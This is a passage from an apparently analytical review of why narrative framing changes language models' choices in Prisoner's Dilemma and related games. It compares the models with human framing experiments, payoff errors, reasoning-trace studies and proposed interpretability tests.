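Sun and colleagues also ran the four Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off, a same-model comparison that MoralSim lacked. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of context in any of the models, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models. However, they used a temperature of 0 without reasoning and 0.6 with it, so temperature may also have affected the results.

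The models also responded to the products' prices and quality. Doubling the premium option's relative price, with quality fixed, lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, while doubling its relative quality, with prices fixed, raised that share by 44 points. A model that responds strongly to the context around a choice can also respond strongly to the facts of the choice.

Context had the most effect when a model's choice without it was close to a toss-up, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. A larger model might seem less sensitive to context only because it already favored one of these products more strongly, and a different set of products could reverse the result.

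Sun and colleagues did not test games, since their questions involve no other player. A buyer who wants a treat may have good reason to pay more for quality, so responding to that context is often sensible. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may use context to infer what a user wants, which could explain why the commercial models reacted so strongly. If the same happens in cooperation games, the story could affect a more capable model more because that model is better at working out what the person in the story cares about.

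## Why does a story change the choice, in people and in models?

People also play the same Prisoner's Dilemma differently when only its name changes, mainly because the name seems to change what they expect of each other. Expectations can't explain the largest story effects in models, because those appeared in games where expecting the other player to cooperate is no reason to cooperate. GPT-4's behaviour in Lorè and Heydari's story about friends fits better with the story changing the model's goal, although their experiment can't distinguish this from several other explanations.

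### The name of the game

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. The game was called the "Wall Street Game" for half of each group and the "Community Game" for the other half, with the same payoffs. Players cooperated more when it was called the Community Game, both in the first round and overall. The first-round difference is more informative because later choices also depend on what the partner has done.

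Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players by reputation to predict their choices. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name, and their assessments of individual players did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

A game's name could change how much people want to cooperate, or how likely they think their partner is to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, separated these possibilities by varying who had a choice and when they made it. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more if the game was called the Community Game than if it was called the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one player had a choice, and also when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done.

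If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore think the word changes people's beliefs about what their partner will do. In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) found that social framing also made no difference in dictator games, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so there is no partner's choice to guess.

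There is a puzzle here, because beliefs alone can't justify cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Cooper and colleagues (1996) put it in their own experimental study of the game, a player should defect whatever she expects her rival to do. With Lorè and Heydari's payoffs (T = 10, R = 5, P = 3, S = 2), cooperating costs 5 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, the average cost is:

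> 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*

More trust makes cooperating more expensive, so a player who cares only about points has less reason to cooperate with a partner they trust.

Beliefs matter once players also care about something else. Take again the friend who would give up 6 points to avoid betraying a cooperator, which lowers T from 10 to 4. The two actions are then worth:

- cooperating: 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*;
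- defecting: 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q*.

Cooperating is better when *q* is above 1/2. If the name "Community Game" raises this player's estimate of *q* from 40% to 60%, the player switches from defecting to cooperating without becoming any kinder. The player dislikes betrayal as much as before, and the name changes only whether that dislike applies.

Later evidence is mixed. In the repeated sequential game of *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, the opposite of the usual result. This difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for players' beliefs, including their beliefs about what others believed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing in public goods games and finds that both preferences and beliefs predicted how much people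 contributed. A name's effect therefore probably depends on what people take it to imply about the other players.

### People and payoffs

People also respond to incentives. In the human experiment that Zheng and colleagues adapted for language models, participants cooperated more when another round was more likely. Liu and colleagues cite public goods experiments in which people's willingness to match others' contributions depended on the payoffs.

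Rescaling the payoffs appears to matter less. In 117 games on a television show, pairs of contestants decided whether to share their winnings or try to take everything, and the size of the pot did not significantly predict their choices. But each pair built its own pot by answering trivia questions, so pairs playing for more money may have differed in other ways. Still, the result contrasts with that for Grok 4.20, whose cooperation rate changed greatly when Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs.

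### The friends had a different goal

The human experiments changed little besides a game's name, while Lorè and Heydari changed the stated purpose of playing. In their business story, a chief executive wants the most profit for the firm, and they end by asking for the best outcome for the firm. In their friends story, a friend wants what is best for the friendship, and they end by asking for "the most harmonious outcome for your friendship".

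A model that defects as an executive and cooperates as a friend may therefore be following its instructions in both cases. If so, changing the goal should change how much the model cooperates, even when the relationship stays the same. Pal and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Without any story, changing the stated goal from the model's own points to fairness raised cooperation in all five of their models.

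The obvious reply is that the points already determine the best choice in a one-off meeting, because both prompts define them as a measure of the player's goal. If the 10 points for betraying a friend measure what is good for the friendship, they already include the harm of the betrayal, and a model that subtracts something for disloyalty counts that harm twice.

This reply is correct as game theory, but the model would have to accept the odd premise that taking 10 points and leaving a friend with 2 is the best thing one can do for the friendship. A human reader might well conclude that the numbers don't fit the story, and choose based on the story.

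It's also unclear what the model would then be maximising. The next table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma under three readings of the goal. Its last column gives the best choice for someone who expects the friend to cooperate.

| What the player maximises | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect |
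| The two friends' total | 10 | 12 | 12 | 6 | Defect |
| Points of the worse-off friend | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Cooperate |

A player who tries to maximize the lower of the two friends' scores would cooperate in all four of Lorè and Heydari's games, provided the other friend was more than 25% likely to cooperate. This matches GPT-4's near-total cooperation in the friends story, and the goal is a fair interpretation of "harmonious". Maximizing the friends' combined score wouldn't produce cooperation, because the total is highest when only one friend betrays the other.

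A direct test would swap the goals, so that two friends each want the most points for themselves and two executives want to preserve good relations between their firms. If the goal explains the difference in cooperation, the executives should now cooperate more than the friends. If the friends still cooperate more, something about friendship matters beyond the stated goal.

### Trusting a friend

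A friend might also seem more likely than a rival executive to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, that would be a good reason for a model to cooperate more, because cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the partner's chance of cooperating exceeds 1/6. Lorè and Heydari printed a Stag Hunt answer in which GPT-4, playing an executive, called defecting safer but cooperated because it expected the other executive to see that mutual cooperation was best for both.

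Comparing choices across the four games can test whether the friends story only raised a points-driven model's trust in its partner. If it did, cooperation should rise in the Stag Hunt, stay the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, and fall or stay the same in Snowdrift, where the best reply to a likely cooperator is to defect. Instead, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 cooperated far more with friends in both Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where extra trust should not have increased cooperation.

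Trust could still contribute in combination with a dislike of betrayal, as it seems to in people. One could test this with the sequential design of Ellingsen and colleagues, letting the model learn the other player's choice before making its own. If the story works through beliefs about what the other player will choose, its effect should then disappear.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* comes fairly close to testing whether a story still changes a model's choices when the model knows what its opponent will do. The programmed opponents made the same choice in every round, so after a few rounds the models had little uncertainty about the next one. Moral stories still raised cooperation in all nine models. This suggests that expectations about the opponent weren't the main cause of the increase, although a moral reason to cooperate may work differently from friendship.

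### What usually happens in such stories

Language models learn from a lot of writing in which friends help each other and competitors try to beat each other. A model might choose what a character in that situation would usually do, without evaluating the payoffs or its partner.

For example, in one of Robinson and Burden's stories, Rafael Nadal prepares for a tennis match against Stefanos Tsitsipas. The "cooperative" choice is to play defensively, and the selfish one is to attack. But tennis players try to win, and people don't ordinarily call attacking play a betrayal of the opponent. Sporting events were among the least cooperative topics for all three models, which is what one would expect whether the models were drawing on ordinary accounts of sport or had inferred that the player's goal was to win.

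Robinson and Burden acknowledge that their experiment showed that context matters but not why. They suspect that the training data and the later training on human feedback both play a large part. For example, they speculate that models cooperate so often in stories about present-day world politics because those stories resemble the idealistic sentiments in feedback data.

Robinson and Burden also suggest that some contexts are common to all three models' training data and others are not. They point out that all three models made the same choice in 88% of stories about allies in 21st-century world politics, but in only 43% of those about allies in the 20th century. But high agreement can arise without any shared influence. Three models that each independently cooperated in 95% of stories would all agree 86% of the time. Corrected for chance, the three models' agreement over the whole set of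 stories was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Typical behaviour in text can't fully explain how models play, because further training changes their play a lot. In the donation game that Liu and colleagues used, further training cut cooperation from 54% to 12% at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation. They varied the training and the payoffs rather than the story, but the same models would be well suited to a test with stories. If the difference between friends and executives already appears in the versions trained only on text, that text is a plausible source. If it appears only after models learn to follow instructions, the goal is the better explanation.

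### Mistakes in reading the payoffs

Some of the older models compared the payoffs incorrectly. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choice as an executive in Harmony, it listed all the payoffs correctly, but then defected on the grounds that the 2 points it would earn in the worst case were more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. In Snowdrift, it wrote that it could earn 10 points by defecting against a cooperator, then wrote that mutual cooperation, at 5 points each, offered the highest potential payoff.

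LLaMa-2 made similar errors. As a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it called 5 points the highest possible score, but two lines later mentioned the 10 it could earn by defecting. As an executive in Harmony, it matched several payoffs to the wrong choices and concluded that defecting was better.

GPT-4 made a different mistake. It tended to call every game a Prisoner's Dilemma, including the Stag Hunt. It then sensibly cooperated in the Stag Hunt, so misnaming a game did not necessarily lead to a wrong choice.

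Misreading alone doesn't explain a story effect, though. A model that confuses its numbers should do so as often in a story about friends as in one about executives, and its errors should have no consistent direction. To produce the effect, the story would have to change which errors the model makes. That could happen if the model leans towards a choice first and then writes arithmetic to support it. LLaMa-2's two errors fit this account, since each favours the choice it went on to make, but two printed examples are too few to establish it.

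Misreading the game is a poor explanation for why stories change newer models' choices. Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game in their high-stakes scenarios and to find its equilibrium. The table compares the models' scores on these tasks with the share of Prisoner's Dilemma stories in which both players cooperated, all as percentages.

| Model | Identified the game | Found the equilibrium | Both cooperated |
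|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 88 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 87 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 | 87 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91 | 81 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 53 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 47 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 16 | 77 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at finding equilibria, yet one mostly defected and the other mostly cooperated. The three models in the table that read the games worst cooperated a lot, so confusion may contribute in their case. Across the models with all three scores, the correlation between finding the equilibrium and cooperating is about −0.4. We would expect a negative correlation if misreading led models to cooperate, but with only 12 models it could easily be chance.

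A prompt could prevent most misreadings of the payoffs by stating that defecting earns the player more whatever the other does. If players cast as friends still cooperate and those cast as executives still defect, misreading doesn't explain the difference. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts partly did this by identifying mutual defection as the equilibrium, and several models still cooperated in every round.

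### Consequences that nobody put in the matrix

Stories also suggest consequences that the payoffs leave out. Lorè and Heydari described the friends' decision as a one-time event, but GPT-4 wrote that the value of the friendship would "carry weight beyond this interaction". Here the model adds a gain or loss that the prompt never mentions, which is different from adopting a new goal because the prompt asks for it.

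Robinson and Burden tried to prevent this by telling models to consider only the given context and ignore future impacts. That instruction rules out worries about retaliation or reputation, but not concern for other people in the story, which can be a reason to defect as well as to cooperate.

One of their stories is set in 1950, when the United States and Britain are each deciding how to help Europe. The cooperative choice is to send more troops, and the selfish one is to concentrate on rebuilding at home and sending economic aid to countries damaged by the war. If both allies choose aid, they achieve only limited success but avoid heavy costs and a possible loss of life. Concern for Europeans or soldiers could therefore lead a model to "defect", whereas concern for the patients in the psychiatrists' story from GT-HarmBench favours cooperation.

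Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that cooperation will rise when defecting hurts outsiders and fall when defecting helps them, even if the players' own payoffs, goals and relationship stay the same. To test this, a researcher could write both versions of the same story.

### What 12,255 explanations can show

The largest collection of written reasoning comes from GT-HarmBench. Cobben and colleagues examined 12,255 reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The researchers used another language model to check the traces for eight kinds of reasoning, such as maximising one's own payoff, seeking the greatest total welfare, or protecting the worst-off party.

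They then compared traces from scenarios where the two players reached the highest total payoff with traces from the rest. In the successful scenarios:

- reasoning about total welfare was 21 percentage points more common;
- reasoning about fairness or the worst-off party was 13 points more common;
- concern about AI safety was 10 points more common;
- reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common.

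The pattern fits the idea that stories make models think about goals and consequences beyond their own points. Two human experts labelled 60 of the traces and found differences in the same directions, but they disagreed about how common some kinds of reasoning were. For example, one found payoff maximisation in 33% of the successful traces, while the other found it in 76%.

Pooling the four models is a bigger problem. Opus had the most reasoning about total welfare and also cooperated the most, so the correlation could come from differences between models. Imagine two models with equal numbers of traces:

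| Imaginary model | Mentions total welfare | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 10% |

Even if mentioning welfare had no connection with the choice within any model, welfare would still appear in 74% of the pooled traces that end in cooperation and only 26% of the others. The comparison needs to hold within each model and each game before we can infer much from it about why a particular model cooperated.

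Success also depends on both players' choices. If one copy of a model cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma for the common good and the other defects, both traces usually count as unsuccessful, which makes it harder to link a player's reasoning to its own choice.

Recognising the game doesn't determine a model's choice either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to equilibria and dominant strategies more than the other three models, but it usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, where defecting is the dominant strategy. The models that Robinson and Burden tested varied their decisions just as much when they named the game as when they didn't, and naming it was associated with only small changes in how often they cooperated.

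### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A model's explanation of its choice is also generated text, and it can be plausible without being accurate. The explanations that Lorè and Heydari collected are open to doubt because they came from separate runs. GPT-3.5 had not written its explanation of Snowdrift before giving the scored answers. In that explanation it chose to cooperate, although it defected in most of the scored runs of the same game with a business context.

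LLaMa-2 is the clearest case of a mismatch between a model's choices and its stated reasons. The friends story greatly raised its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the explanation Lorè and Heydari print for its cooperating with a friend discusses only points, not friendship. They report that most of its explanations were like this.

GPT-4, by contrast, gave several reasons for cooperating with a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cited the goal of benefiting the friendship, the likelihood that the friend would cooperate, and the value of the friendship after the game. It never mentioned the 10 points it could earn by defecting on a cooperator. This answer supports four of the explanations: a different goal, trust, outside consequences and a failure to take in the payoffs.

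Reasoning that comes before the answer is better evidence than an explanation given afterward, because it can influence the choice. To test whether it does, a researcher could take a trace that ends in cooperation, delete every reference to the friendship, and have the model continue from the edited reasoning. If the model still cooperates, those references probably weren't necessary for the choice. Inserting a false reason, such as a claim that the other player always defects, would similarly test the influence of beliefs.

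### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside the network instead of the written reasons. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this and attribute the suppression of equilibrium play to what they call a "cooperative-override circuit". But the total cooperation they observed depended on the action names "Cooperate" and "Defect", so their explanation doesn't automatically apply to Lorè and Heydari's friends scenario, where the choices were C and D.

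The trust explanation would be well suited to a test of the model's internal activity. A researcher could train a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from that activity whether a prompt states that the other player will cooperate or that they won't. The researcher could then apply the probe to the friends and business stories, which don't specify what the other player will do. If the friends story produces activity resembling "the other player will cooperate", the model may have formed that expectation without being told.

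Showing that a story changes what a model expects the other player to do wouldn't show that the expectation affects its choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes a gap between models' beliefs and their actions, so a story could change one without changing the other. To test this, a researcher would have to alter the model's internal activity directly so that it expects the other player to defect, while keeping the story that the players are friends. If the model then stops cooperating, the expectation affects the choice. If it still cooperates, the researcher can next examine how the model represents its goal.
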